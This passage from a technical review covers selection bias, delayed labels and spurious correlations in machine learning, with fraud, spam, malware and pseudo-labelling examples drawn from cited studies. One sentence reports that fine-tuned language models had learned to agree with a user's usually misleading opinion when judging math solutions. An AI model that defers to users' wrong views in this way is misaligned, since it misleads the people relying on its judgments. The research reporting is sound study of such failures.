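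Each day, a classifier trained on the labels available the day before scores all the new transactions. Investigators check the 100 cards with the riskiest transactions, phone the cardholders, and label all the recent transactions on those cards. All other transactions stay unlabelled until the latency period, δ days, has passed. At the end of day t, the bank therefore has two kinds of labels:

- **Alert feedback, F(t):** the recent transactions on the cards that investigators checked on day t.
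- **Delayed labels, D(t−δ):** all transactions from day t−δ, whether or not anyone flagged them.

The previous classifier determines which transactions get alert feedback. If investigators labelled only the flagged transactions, the labels would be missing at random, because the classifier's score depends only on the features. But the probability of being labelled would be 1 above the alert threshold and 0 below it, so the feedback would contain no evidence about transactions below the threshold. Investigators also label the other transactions on the same card, which adds some low-scoring examples. Since fraudsters often use a stolen card several times, these transactions are probably more likely to be fraudulent than transactions with the same features on other cards, which would make the labels missing not at random.

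The delayed labels cover every transaction, so they are not selected in this way, but they are at least δ days old. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assume in their formal model that all these labels are correct, so their experiments don't include immature negatives.

A simple approach is to pool all the labels and train one classifier, but the delayed labels then vastly outnumber the feedback. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on the feedback and another on the delayed labels, and averaged their fraud probabilities:

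P(fraud | x) = 0.5 × P_feedback(fraud | x) + 0.5 × P_delayed(fraud | x)

Both classifiers were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. With δ set to 7 days, the feedback classifier used the latest 15 days of feedback and the delayed classifier used 8 days of older, complete labels. For comparison, the researchers trained an idealised classifier on correct labels for every transaction from the latest 7 days, labels that no real bank would have. The table shows how many of the 100 cards checked each day were fraudulent, and the AUC over all transactions.

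| Training labels | Fraudulent cards, 2013 | Fraudulent cards, 2014–15 | AUC, 2013 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed, averaged | 35 | 37 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 32 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| All recent transactions (idealised) | 25 | 30 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Feedback and delayed, pooled | 22 | 25 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Delayed only | 21 | 25 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Averaging found 12 or 13 more fraudulent cards a day than pooling, with the same number of checks. The gain seems to come from giving the feedback more weight, not from separate training itself. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each of the 8 days of delayed labels. The benchmark averaged these and the feedback classifier equally, so the feedback classifier had one ninth of the weight. Raising its share to one half increased the number of fraudulent cards found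 from 24 to 37 in the 2013 data and from 26 to 39 in the later data.

The idealised classifier found 4 or 5 more fraudulent cards a day than the one trained only on delayed labels. Both used complete labels from a similar number of days, so this difference is a fair estimate of how many fraudulent cards are missed because the labels are old. More feedback can make up for a longer delay. When the researchers increased the delay to 15 days and used 30 days of feedback, averaging found 38 fraudulent cards a day in both datasets, compared with 25 for pooling.

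The feedback classifier had the lowest AUC but found more fraudulent cards than the idealised classifier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that, to rank the riskiest cards, a classifier should give more weight to training examples that are about as risky. The way they built the forests probably contributed, because each tree used all the frauds in its training data but only a random sample of the genuine transactions. Most genuine transactions in the complete data would be easy to recognise, but those in the feedback include many false alarms, which a classifier must tell apart from fraud at the top of the ranking. The comparison is not exact, because the feedback covered 15 days and the idealised labels only 7. Still, the selection seems to have helped the classifier choose 100 cards, even though it reduced performance over all transactions.

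### Weighting the feedback made it worse

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to remove the selection bias by importance weighting, which counts some labelled examples more than others so that the labelled set resembles the target distribution. They gave each feedback example the weight P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x, y), so transactions that were unlikely to be labelled counted for more. They applied this weighting only to the feedback classifier.

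| | Unweighted, 2013 | Weighted, 2013 | Unweighted, 2014–15 | Weighted, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | 32 | 25 | 32 | 26 |
| Share of alerts that were fraud | 73% | 59% | 73% | 68% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The researchers attribute this to the close link between a transaction's chance of being labelled and its risk of fraud. The weights reduce the influence of the riskiest transactions, which are the most useful for producing precise alerts. This accounts for the drop in fraudulent cards, but the AUC also fell, even though it covers all transactions and a closer match to the target distribution should have raised it. One reason may be that weights cannot make up for the low-risk transactions that never entered the feedback. The weighted version also used a different kind of random forest, which may explain some of the decline.

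As a check, the researchers replaced the alert feedback with a random selection of transactions above €500, and this time weighting did improve the classifier. They describe this selection as covariate shift, but they also kept the same proportion of fraud as in the feedback, so the selection depended on the class as well as the amount. The check shows that their weighting method can work, but it doesn't isolate why the method failed on alerts.

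### A model that chooses its own training data

If a classifier wrongly gives some kind of fraud a low score, investigators never check it, so their feedback on alerts can't correct the error. A bank will hear about some of these frauds later from cardholders, but an insurer often has no second source because it discovers fraud only in the claims it investigates.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) shows that if an insurer's choice of claims to investigate depends only on earlier observations, it can update its model with the same formula as if it had picked claims at random. This agrees with Rubin's result that an analyst can ignore the missingness process when data are missing at random. But using the right formula doesn't guarantee that the model's estimates will converge to the true values. An insurer that always investigates the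 claims with the highest predicted fraud probability may keep investigating similar claims and learn little about how fraud varies among the others.

Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims to investigate at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted fraud probability. Likely frauds are still the most likely to be investigated, but every claim has some chance. In their simulations, this strategy appeared to recover the model's true parameters, while always investigating the claims with the highest predicted probabilities could fail to do so. They have not proved this in general, and they only conjecture the conditions under which a strategy succeeds.

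Random checks also have an immediate drawback, because investigators can check only a few cards a day and each check of a probably genuine payment leaves a riskier one unchecked. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered letting the classifier request labels for informative transactions, but rejected the idea as unrealistic because investigators with so little time would ignore the requests. That drawback is a reason to keep the random share small, but without any random checks, a bank or insurer can't tell what its alerts are missing.

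### Does it help to use labels as soon as they arrive?

Banks often identify frauds before they can confirm that other payments were genuine. A model that updates after every new label could learn from new frauds weeks before one that retrains on complete monthly batches. Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*.

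The main dataset contained about 6.5 million bank accounts that customers had newly added as recipients of transfers. The models had to predict which accounts fraudsters would use within 30 days, about 0.1% of the total. The bank identified most of these within a few days and labelled all remaining accounts genuine after 30 days. The models that updated continuously could learn from each fraud as soon as the bank identified it. The table shows each model's average precision over eight months, on a scale of 0 to 100.

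| Model | How it updated | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | After every label | 14.2 |
| XGBoost | Never, after training on three months | 19.9 |
| XGBoost | Monthly, on the latest month | 19.2 |
| XGBoost | Monthly, on the latest three months | 23.4 |

Even without updates, XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, did better than the best continuously updated model. Retraining it on a single recent month did not improve on the old model, which was trained on three months of data. Amekoe and colleagues attribute this to fraud being so rare that one month contains too few examples. The number of frauds in the training data thus mattered at least as much as how recent they were.

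The two approaches also used different learning algorithms, so these results don't show that early labels are useless. The researchers also didn't measure whether the early labels, most of which are frauds, biased the continuously updated models. On artificial datasets, they gave every example a random delay unrelated to its class. Longer delays slowed every model's recovery after the data changed, but the best batch model usually still matched or beat the best continuously updated one.

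In *Towards more realistic evaluations*, Botacin and Gomes (2025) found that delay did more harm in malware detection. They arranged Android apps in the order they appeared and divided them into 250 periods of 500 apps. A drift detector compared the classifier's predictions with the correct labels and triggered retraining when errors became more common. The researchers measured users' exposure by adding one point for each period that each malicious app went undetected. When labels arrived 81 periods late, exposure was about 50% higher than with immediate labels. With longer delays, retraining had no benefit. The periods don't correspond to a fixed number of days, so the result doesn't show how long a security company can wait for labels.

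Malware labels arrive late partly because analysis takes time and capacity is limited. Botacin and Gomes therefore varied how many apps a company could analyse per period and which apps it sent for analysis. The figures below give exposure as a percentage of what it would be if the company could analyse every app at once.

| Apps analysed per period | All apps sent | Only apps with confidence below 80% | Only apps with confidence below 60% |
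|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 172% | 153% | 175% |
| 50 | 139% | 150% | 174% |
| 300 | 104% | 131% | 172% |

Sending only the apps that the classifier labelled with low confidence helped when the company could analyse just 10 per period, and only with the 80% threshold. With more capacity, sending everything worked better despite the delays. The likely reason, as in Silcock and Löwe's hate speech experiment, is that a classifier can give wrong labels with high confidence to new kinds of examples, in this case new kinds of malware.

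Pseudo-labels can stand in for correct labels until those arrive, as *ADAPT* (2025) proposes for malware detection. In Botacin and Gomes's simulation, with all apps sent for analysis, pseudo-labels from a second classifier reduced exposure from 172% to 143% when correct labels were scarce because the company could analyse only 10 apps per period. They raised exposure from 104% to 124% when it could analyse 300.

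Another response is to use a method that needs fewer labels. Han and colleagues first trained a model on unlabelled payment histories, then fine-tuned it on confirmed outcomes. For a digital wallet business, fine-tuning on 10% of the training labels, including only 76 frauds, gave better results than training from scratch on all of them. Needing fewer labels makes it easier to discard immature ones, but the confirmed frauds that remain may still be those that people discovered fastest.

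### What a missing label reveals

The longer a suspicious payment goes without a fraud report, the less likely it is to be fraudulent. If 10% of a group of such payments are fraudulent and reports again take 30 days on average, the probability of fraud for a payment with no report falls from 10% to 8.1% after 7 days and to about 0.6% after 90 days. Recording the payment as genuine on day 7 treats that 8.1% as zero, while discarding it wastes the information that no report has arrived.

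Gaikwad (2026) analyses how much this information is worth in *Delay Complexity Dimension*. Suppose a learner waits for a fixed period, and a share q of the labels arrive in time. The usual approach treats n examples as worth about qn labelled ones. Gaikwad instead calculates the effective coverage, η, which also counts what the missing labels reveal. If every example has the same chance of a timely label,

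η = q + (1 − q) × r

where r is the proportion by which a missing label reduces the uncertainty about the class. If the delay is unrelated to the class once the features are known, r is 0 and only the labels that arrived count. If a missing label reveals the class with certainty, r is 1 and nothing is lost. It can also be negative. When genuine cases are common and get their labels quickly, a missing label can turn a payment that was almost certainly genuine into a doubtful one.

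The delay complexity dimension is d/η, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is, and η is the effective coverage. Gaikwad proves that, in the hardest cases, any method needs a number of examples proportional to (d/η)/ε² to get within ε of the lowest error rate the family can achieve. Halving the effective coverage therefore doubles this number.

In a simulation where half the labels always arrived in time, a learner needed 3,200 examples to get within one percentage point of the best possible error rate when the delay carried no information, but only 1,600 when the delay was highly informative. In another simulation, where the delay depended on the class, classifiers that discarded the unlabelled examples or treated them as negative still had an error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the best possible after 6,400 examples, and more data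 had stopped helping. A method that replaced each missing label with the probability of the class, given the features and the delay, approached the best possible error rate.

Gaikwad also shows that waiting can be better than using labels immediately, even when it leaves fewer examples. In a simulation, early labels were often wrong but became more accurate with time, and the learner had a fixed period in which to collect them. The excess error fell from 6.8 percentage points with no wait to almost zero with a moderate one, then rose again as longer waits left fewer usable examples. The simulated data did not change over time, so the best wait would probably be shorter in fraud detection, where old labels become stale.

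Records of about 16 million clicks on online advertisements, published by the company Criteo, gave a more realistic test. The label was whether a click led to a purchase within 30 days. Knowing whether a purchase had happened in the first 12 hours provided about 45% of the information about the final outcome. When the wait was short, a classifier that treated the purchases so far as final had an AUC about 0.02 lower than one trained on the eventual labels. The gap disappeared once the wait reached 30 days.

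Gaikwad's upper and lower bounds on the number of examples match for balanced classes, but whether they match when one class is rare, as with fraud, remains open. In the simulations, the method that used the missing labels also received the true delay distribution, which a bank would have to estimate from older cases. That estimate would be wrong if victims now report fraud faster or slower than before, and it would miss frauds that nobody ever reports.

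## Why does a model learn a pattern that holds only in the labelled set?

Suppose an email provider handles 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are spam. The word "calendar" appears in 5% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. Analysts learn of a spam campaign built around fake calendar invitations, so they search for the word, find the campaign's 50 messages and label them as spam. For comparison, they also label 50 legitimate messages picked at random. On average, 2.5 of these contain "calendar".

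A classifier trained on these 100 labels can do very well just by marking every message that contains "calendar" as spam.

| | Labelled set | All mail |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 100,000 |
| Messages flagged | 52.5 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 95% | 1% |
| Recall | 100% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 94.1% |

On all mail, the rule is no better than blocking 5,000 messages at random, which would also catch about 50 spam messages. A filter that blocked nothing would be 99% accurate. The provider can't detect the rule's failure by testing it on held-out messages from the labelled set, because the rule is about 97.5% accurate on those messages too.

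### How selection links a harmless word to spam

The analysts labelled every spam message with the word, no spam without it, and about one in 2,000 legitimate messages regardless of the word. Since word and class are independent in the target distribution, the share of the labelled set with word status w and class y is proportional to

P(w) × P(y) × P(S=1 | w, y)

Word and class stay independent in the labelled set only if the propensity is the product of one factor that depends only on the word and another that depends only on the class. The analysts could have met this condition by choosing messages by the word alone, or by labelling extra spam regardless of its words. But they used the word to choose spam and not legitimate mail, which made word and class dependent in the labelled set.

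The odds ratio measures the strength of the resulting link. It is the odds of spam among messages with the word, divided by the odds among messages without it, so 1 means no link. Selection changes it as follows:

odds ratio in labelled set = odds ratio in target distribution × (a × d) / (b × c)

Here a and b are the propensities of spam with and without the word, and c and d are those of legitimate mail with and without it. In the earlier "invoice" example, a was 0.5 and the others were 0.05, which turned an odds ratio of 1 into 10. In the "calendar" example, b was 0, so the ratio has no finite value. If the analysts had also labelled one in ten of the spam messages without that word, the ratio would still be 10.

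A model can learn a pattern that holds only in the labelled set because of collider bias. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and looking only at cases where it has a particular value can make unrelated causes appear related. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) applies this idea to image datasets, where one hidden factor determines the class, another does not, and both influence whether an image enters the dataset. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) points out that selecting on a consequence of the collider has the same kind of effect. For example, a suspicious subject line and a spam-like body may both lead recipients to forward a message to the security team, which labels what it receives. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) concludes that a model trained on such data may learn associations that describe how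 people formed the dataset rather than the subject of the data.

An experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) created a spurious regularity by filtering restaurant reviews, without changing any review or its label. The training set contained only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that did not. Models trained on these 4,038 reviews learned to predict positive sentiment from the mention of ambiance. The researchers kept 4,279 counter-examples for testing, and across both sets the rule is right slightly less than half the time.

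### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

A model can also learn a false rule by chance. Suppose the analysts had labelled 50 spam and 50 legitimate messages, all chosen at random within their class. A word that appears in 5% of messages, whatever their class, has about a 0.8% chance of turning up in at least five of the spam messages and none of the legitimate ones. If 1,000 words are that common, about eight will look like reliable signs of spam. This is ordinary overfitting. The eight words don't help the model classify another random sample, so test accuracy is lower than training accuracy. With 1,000 labels, such coincidences practically disappear.

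More labels chosen by the analysts' method would not remove the "calendar" rule. With 500 messages from similar campaigns and 500 random legitimate ones, the word would appear in all the spam and about 25 of the legitimate messages. The provider would have a more precise estimate of how well the word separates spam from legitimate mail in the labelled set, rather than in all its mail. Only labels chosen in another way, such as by a random audit, could contradict the rule.

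Larger samples can make a weak selection effect look more convincing. *Competency Problems* (2021) models human bias in data collection as rejection sampling, in which people discard some candidate examples more often than others. It proves that any amount of such bias makes statistically significant spurious correlations more likely as the dataset grows. Suppose selection raises a word's frequency to 6% in labelled spam, compared with 5% in labelled legitimate mail. With 50 messages per class, that difference is about 0.2 standard errors, which is too small to detect. With 50,000 per class, it is about 7 standard errors, and a statistical test would show a highly significant association between the word and spam.

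SNLI, a widely used language benchmark, illustrates how a spurious pattern can go undetected in testing. For each pair of sentences, a model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small model, ELECTRA-Small, reached 61.6% accuracy when trained on the second sentence alone, compared with 33.3% for always guessing one class and 89.4% for the same model with both sentences. The model could predict many answers from patterns in how people wrote the second sentences, without comparing the two. People wrote these sentences rather than selecting them from a pool, so this is only an analogy for biased labelling, but biased labelling can hide a spurious pattern from testing in the same way.

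### When several rules fit the same labels

Suppose the 50 campaign messages also link to fake login pages, as most other spam does, and that two or three of the labelled legitimate messages quote such a link to warn colleagues. The link is part of what makes these messages spam, and a rule based on it would work far better in use. But both rules are about 97.5% accurate on the labelled set. The training loss depends only on the labels and the predicted probabilities, so minimising it does not favour the link if the two rules predict equally well.

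Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, built an extreme case with film reviews. They added a fixed marker to the start of every negative training review and fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters. The model classified every review correctly when the marker matched the sentiment as in training. On a test set where half the reviews of each class carried the marker, accuracy was 51%, down from 88% before fine-tuning. The text of the reviews still predicted their sentiment, and the model had been able to use it before fine-tuning, although Sun and Troitskii describe the marker as the only signal available to learn. Fine-tuning made the model rely instead on the marker, which predicted the training labels perfectly.

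If the causal features predict the label imperfectly, also using a spurious cue lowers the training loss. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a model that classifies biographies as attorney or paralegal. In the training data, 95% of the people in one occupation had one gender and 95% of those in the other occupation had the other. If gender and the job description are independent within each occupation, the best prediction on that data multiplies or divides the odds from the job description by 19, depending on gender. A description that favours "attorney" by 4 to 1 therefore gives "attorney" a probability of only 17% if the person's gender is the one more common among the paralegals. This is the correct probability for the training distribution, so a better optimiser or a longer training run would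 not remove the model's reliance on gender.

Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data in which gender and occupation were linked, then tested them on data in which the link was reversed. The models' average AUC was 0.38, worse than chance. The same models scored 0.76 without fine-tuning and 0.95 after fine-tuning on data in which gender and occupation were unrelated. The low score therefore came mainly from the training data, not from an inability to recognise the jobs.

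In a second task, the models judged whether a mathematical solution was correct, and each input ended with a user's opinion that was usually misleading in the test. Average AUC was 0.08 after fine-tuning on biased data, but it was already 0.11 without fine-tuning. The models had learned to agree with the user in earlier training, so a biased labelled set is not the only possible source of a spurious regularity.

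### Why simple cues often win

When several cues predict the class, a network usually learns the easiest one first. With the standard classification loss, how much each example contributes to an update depends on the difference between the predicted probability and the label. A spam message that starts with a prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.5. Once "calendar" raises the prediction to 0.98, the error falls to 0.02, and the message contributes only a twenty-fifth as much to learning about fake login links. Researchers call this gradient starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why image networks relied on a few coarse patterns, even though a larger number of fine-grained patterns predicted the class better.

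Shah and colleagues tested this preference in 2020 with images made of two halves. One half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a car or a truck, and either half was enough to determine the class. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), they found that predictions depended entirely on the digit, whatever the network's size, and that replacing the vehicle made no difference. The 2026 paper disputes the conclusion that networks ignore the vehicle. It finds that the networks generally do pick up the vehicle half, based on the highest-ranked components of what they learned. Both findings could be correct, since a network can represent a feature that has little influence on its final prediction.

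The preference also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar two-part images and made networks rely more on either half by changing only the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. But this did not fully prevent shortcut learning, and with enough training the networks came to rely mainly on the simple features.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a network should switch from one cue to another. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the extra bits needed to correct its predictions on each of N examples:

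total cost = description of the rule + N × average extra cost per example

A complicated rule takes more bits to describe than a simple one, so it is the better choice only if it saves enough bits across the labelled examples. If it takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.3 bits per label, it becomes the better choice beyond 3,000 labels. In experiments with coloured digits, Marty and colleagues varied how complex and how predictive the cues were. The dataset sizes at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976 with the theory's predictions, although the networks switched gradually and the theory's idealised learner switched all at once.

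More data had opposite effects in their two scenarios. When colour was an easy but less reliable clue than the digit's shape, more examples led networks to use the shape. When the images also contained watermarks that were hard to learn but predicted the training labels better than the shape did, more examples led networks to switch from the shape to the watermarks. The "calendar" rule is a worse case than either. It is simpler than the rule about login links and at least as accurate in the labelled set, so under this theory no number of similarly chosen labels would make the model switch.

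### Do larger models make it worse?

A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. Such models often have better average accuracy, but *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that they could do much worse on examples that contradict a spurious cue. In the first dataset, a set of celebrity photographs called CelebA, the task was to recognise blonde hair, which was more common among women. The second, Waterbirds, shows water birds mostly against water and land birds mostly against land.

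Sagawa and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by class and cue, and recorded the error of the group with the highest error. They weighted the training loss so that all four groups counted equally. For CelebA they varied the width of a neural network, and for Waterbirds they varied the number of random features that a simple classifier computed from a pretrained network's output.

| | Best smaller model | Overparameterised models |
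|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst-group error | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group error | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The large models had no training errors even in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues argue that these models used the spurious cue for most examples and memorised the exceptions. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, the spurious cue matched the class in 90% of them and was easy to read, while the features that truly indicated the class were noisy. A model relying on the spurious cue had to memorise about 300 exceptions. Even the best possible rule based on the true features would get about 16% of examples wrong, leaving nearly 480 to memorise. Large models learned the spurious rule, which required less memorisation. When the cue matched the class in only half the examples, relying on it would have left 1,500 exceptions, and larger models no longer did worse than smaller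 ones.

They also proved a version of this for a linear classifier. If the spurious cue is strong enough and there are enough irrelevant features for memorisation, the classifier's worst-group error is at least two-thirds, while a smaller model can stay below one quarter under similar conditions. Discarding examples until the groups were the same size reversed the effect of model size. On CelebA, a large model trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. But weighting and discarding both require examples of every group, and the labelled set in the "calendar" example contains no spam without the word "calendar".

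The harm from larger models depended on weighting the groups during training. With unweighted training, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group results at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested unweighted training more widely and found that larger models did not worsen worst-group results. Pretrained models often improved with size. On Waterbirds, replacing an 18-layer pretrained network with a 152-layer one reduced worst-group error by about 18%. These results mostly limit the earlier conclusion to weighted training. On MultiNLI, another sentence-pair dataset, *AGRO* (2022) found that larger size and better pretraining raised average and worst-group accuracy together, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

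LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the effect of model size also depends on how the classes are balanced. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all their training data. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse. No single method was best everywhere, because discarding examples from the larger class can also remove the few that contradict the cue.

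Later theory supports the role of memorisation. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studied a linear classifier that learned a spurious feature quickly and a reliable one slowly. When examples had no random details of their own, the classifier had to learn the reliable feature to fit the exceptions to the spurious pattern. When examples had such details, it used them to memorise the exceptions and no longer needed the reliable feature. A few counter-examples in the labelled set may therefore not correct a model that can memorise them.

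*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can also make a linear regression model rely on a spurious feature, even when that feature adds no information beyond the true ones. With enough data and no penalty, the model's expected reliance on the spurious feature was zero. But the penalty that gave the lowest error on test data from the same distribution lay in a range where that reliance was positive and rising. Tuning the penalty on held-out labelled data could therefore increase the model's use of the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli also proved that one kind of overparameterised model behaves like regularised regression. By contrast, Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation reduced worst-group error in large models trained with group weights, so the effect of a penalty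 seems to depend on whether it mainly limits memorisation or spreads weight across correlated features.

Pretraining reduces the problem in current language models but does not remove it. Marty and colleagues suggest that a model needs fewer labels to make it worthwhile to use a helpful feature it already has, which may explain why larger pretrained models often do better. Yet fine-tuning reversed the rankings of the models that Matton and colleagues tested, which had up to 12 billion parameters. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training language models further, with spurious correlations of 10% and 90%. Performance often, but not always, fell with the stronger correlation, and no method was best on every task. Both groups deliberately inserted strong spurious cues, so their results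 show that pretrained models can fail in this way but not how often they fail with real labelled sets.

### Harm without a false link

Even when labels are missing at random, a model can learn the wrong pattern if it is too simple to represent how a message's features relate to its class. Under the earlier attachment rule, reviewers would label 1,000 of the 10,000 messages with attachments and 90 of the 90,000 without.

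Now suppose the word "urgent" is equally common in messages with and without attachments. It raises the chance of spam by 20 percentage points when there is an attachment and has no effect otherwise. A linear model that allows only one effect for "urgent" averages the two. Fitted to the labelled set, where 92% of messages have attachments, it estimates an effect of about 18 points. Fitted to all mail, it would estimate 2. The model fitted to the labelled set is therefore most accurate for messages with attachments, where labels are dense, but 90% of all mail has no attachment.

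A model with separate effects for the two groups avoids this compromise. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a broad class of problems, ordinary unweighted fitting is essentially the best possible method when the model can represent the true relationship. This guarantee fails when the model cannot represent it, and *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how unweighted fitting may then not converge to the best answer for the target distribution, however much data it uses.

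The more flexible model still lacks evidence, however, because it must estimate the effect of "urgent" in messages without attachments from 90 labelled messages, only four or five of which are spam. If reviewers never read such messages, the model has no labels for them, and any predictions for them fit the labelled set equally well. Its predictions for these messages, which make up 90% of the mail, then depend on how its design and training lead it to extrapolate. It may carry over the 20-point effect from messages with attachments, and the training loss would not penalize this.

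## Do unlabelled examples correct the bias or amplify it?

The unlabelled pool contains the examples that reviewers skipped, so it could in principle reveal where the labelled set is unrepresentative. But pseudo-labels come from a model trained on the biased labelled set, so they can reproduce its bias.

### One round of pseudo-labelling

Suppose a photo site trains a model to tell dogs from foxes. Its users like tagging dogs, so the labelled set has 50 dogs and one fox, while the unlabelled pool has 1,000 of each. The model confidently and correctly classifies most of the dogs in the pool. It also confidently mistakes some foxes for dogs, and only a few foxes pass the confidence threshold as foxes.

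| | Dogs | Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by users | 50 | 1 |
| In the pool | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pseudo-labelled "dog" | 900 | 200 |
| Pseudo-labelled "fox" | 0 | 50 |
| Below the threshold | 100 | 750 |

The next training set has 1,150 images labelled "dog" and 51 labelled "fox", although the two animals are equally common. The ratio has fallen from 50:1 to about 23:1, but the labels have become less accurate. The users' labels were all correct, whereas 200 of the 251 foxes now in the training set are labelled "dog". Someone who checked only the overall accuracy of the pseudo-labels could easily miss this, because 83% of them are correct.

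The threshold acts as a second round of selection, because a dog in the pool had a 90% chance of getting a correct pseudo-label and a fox had a 5% chance. That leaves 750 foxes still unlabelled. After retraining, the model may correctly classify the ones that resemble the 50 correctly labelled foxes, but it will probably label the ones that resemble the 200 mislabelled foxes as dogs, with more confidence than before.

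*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network predicted. Training on a mistake makes the network more confident in it, so the mistake becomes harder to correct. This happens even without biased selection. With 4,000 class-balanced labels on CIFAR-10, simple pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4%. Mixup, which trains the network on blended pairs of images with their labels blended in the same proportions, reduced this to 7.2%. Blended labels discourage extreme confidence, so the network fits its own mistakes less closely.

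With only 500 labels, mixup alone left an error rate of 32.1%. A batch of 100 training images contained about one with a true label, so pseudo-labels dominated the training. Arazo and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of truly labelled images per batch. This is sensible when the labelled images are representative, but on the photo site it would show the network the same 50 dogs and one fox more often.

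### Removing labels by class

Hu and colleagues tested what skewed labelling does to FixMatch. They started from CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and kept the labels of only N_i images in class i:

N_i = N_max × γ^(−(i−1)/(C−1))

Here C is the number of classes, N_max is the number of labels in the largest class, and γ is the ratio of labels in the largest class to labels in the smallest. With N_max and γ both set to 50, the first class has 50 labels, the second about 32, and the tenth one, for a total of about 140. The researchers chose images at random within each class and left the pool balanced. The propensity therefore depends only on the class, and the labels are missing not at random.

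FixMatch applied the same 0.95 confidence threshold to every class. The network's average confidence was above 0.95 for images from the popular classes and below 0.05 for images from the rare classes. The accepted pseudo-labels were therefore about as skewed as the original labels, and FixMatch increased the bias towards popular classes.

Hu and colleagues changed both the training on true labels and the choice of pseudo-labels. The first change relies on P(x | y) being the same in the labelled set as in the target distribution, as in any class-prior shift. By Bayes' rule, fitting P(x | y) amounts to maximising

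log P(y | x) − log P(y)

where P(y) is the average probability that the network currently gives to class y, which the training program tracks as a moving average. The second term penalises a network that assigns too many images to the classes it already favours. Hu and colleagues present this as weighting each labelled example by the inverse of a propensity score. However, the score in their formula never lies between 0 and 1, so it can't be the propensity P(S=1 | x, y). It is better understood as an adjustment for class frequency.

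The second change gives each class its own threshold:

threshold for class c = 0.95 × (P(c) / P(most predicted class))^β

The exponent β controls how far the threshold falls for classes that the network seldom predicts. If β is 0.5 and the network predicts foxes one-ninth as often as dogs, the threshold is 0.95 for dogs and about 0.32 for foxes. Earlier work supports lowering the threshold for rare classes, because it found that the predictions a fixed threshold discards for these classes are almost always correct. The full method, CADR, combines both changes and adds a term meant to keep training unbiased if either of them is right.

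| Method, CIFAR-10 with γ = 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FixMatch | 65.6% |
| FixMatch, labelled images weighted by inverse class count | 66.0% |
| FixMatch, labelled images resampled to balance the classes | 65.5% |
| FixMatch with class-aware weights | 89.5% |
| FixMatch with class-aware thresholds | 88.2% |
| CADR | 93.8% |

Balancing the labelled set alone hardly helped. Counting one fox 50 times adds no information about what other foxes look like, and the fixed threshold still rejects most of them. Both successful changes used the network's predictions on the pool to identify neglected classes. When the researchers instead scaled the thresholds by labelled class counts, accuracy was only 71.9%.

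FixMatch's accuracy was 23 percentage points lower with these 140 labels than with the original paper's 40 balanced ones (88.6%). The test with γ = 100 allows a comparison between label sets of more similar size. FixMatch reached 72.3% with about 250 labels in that test, compared with 94.9% with 250 balanced labels.

However, the balanced results come from 2^20 training steps, while Hu and colleagues trained on the skewed labels for 2^17, one-eighth as many. Longer training might have narrowed the gap. But CADR reached 93.8% in 2^17 steps, so the data and the number of steps were enough for a method that accounted for the skew.

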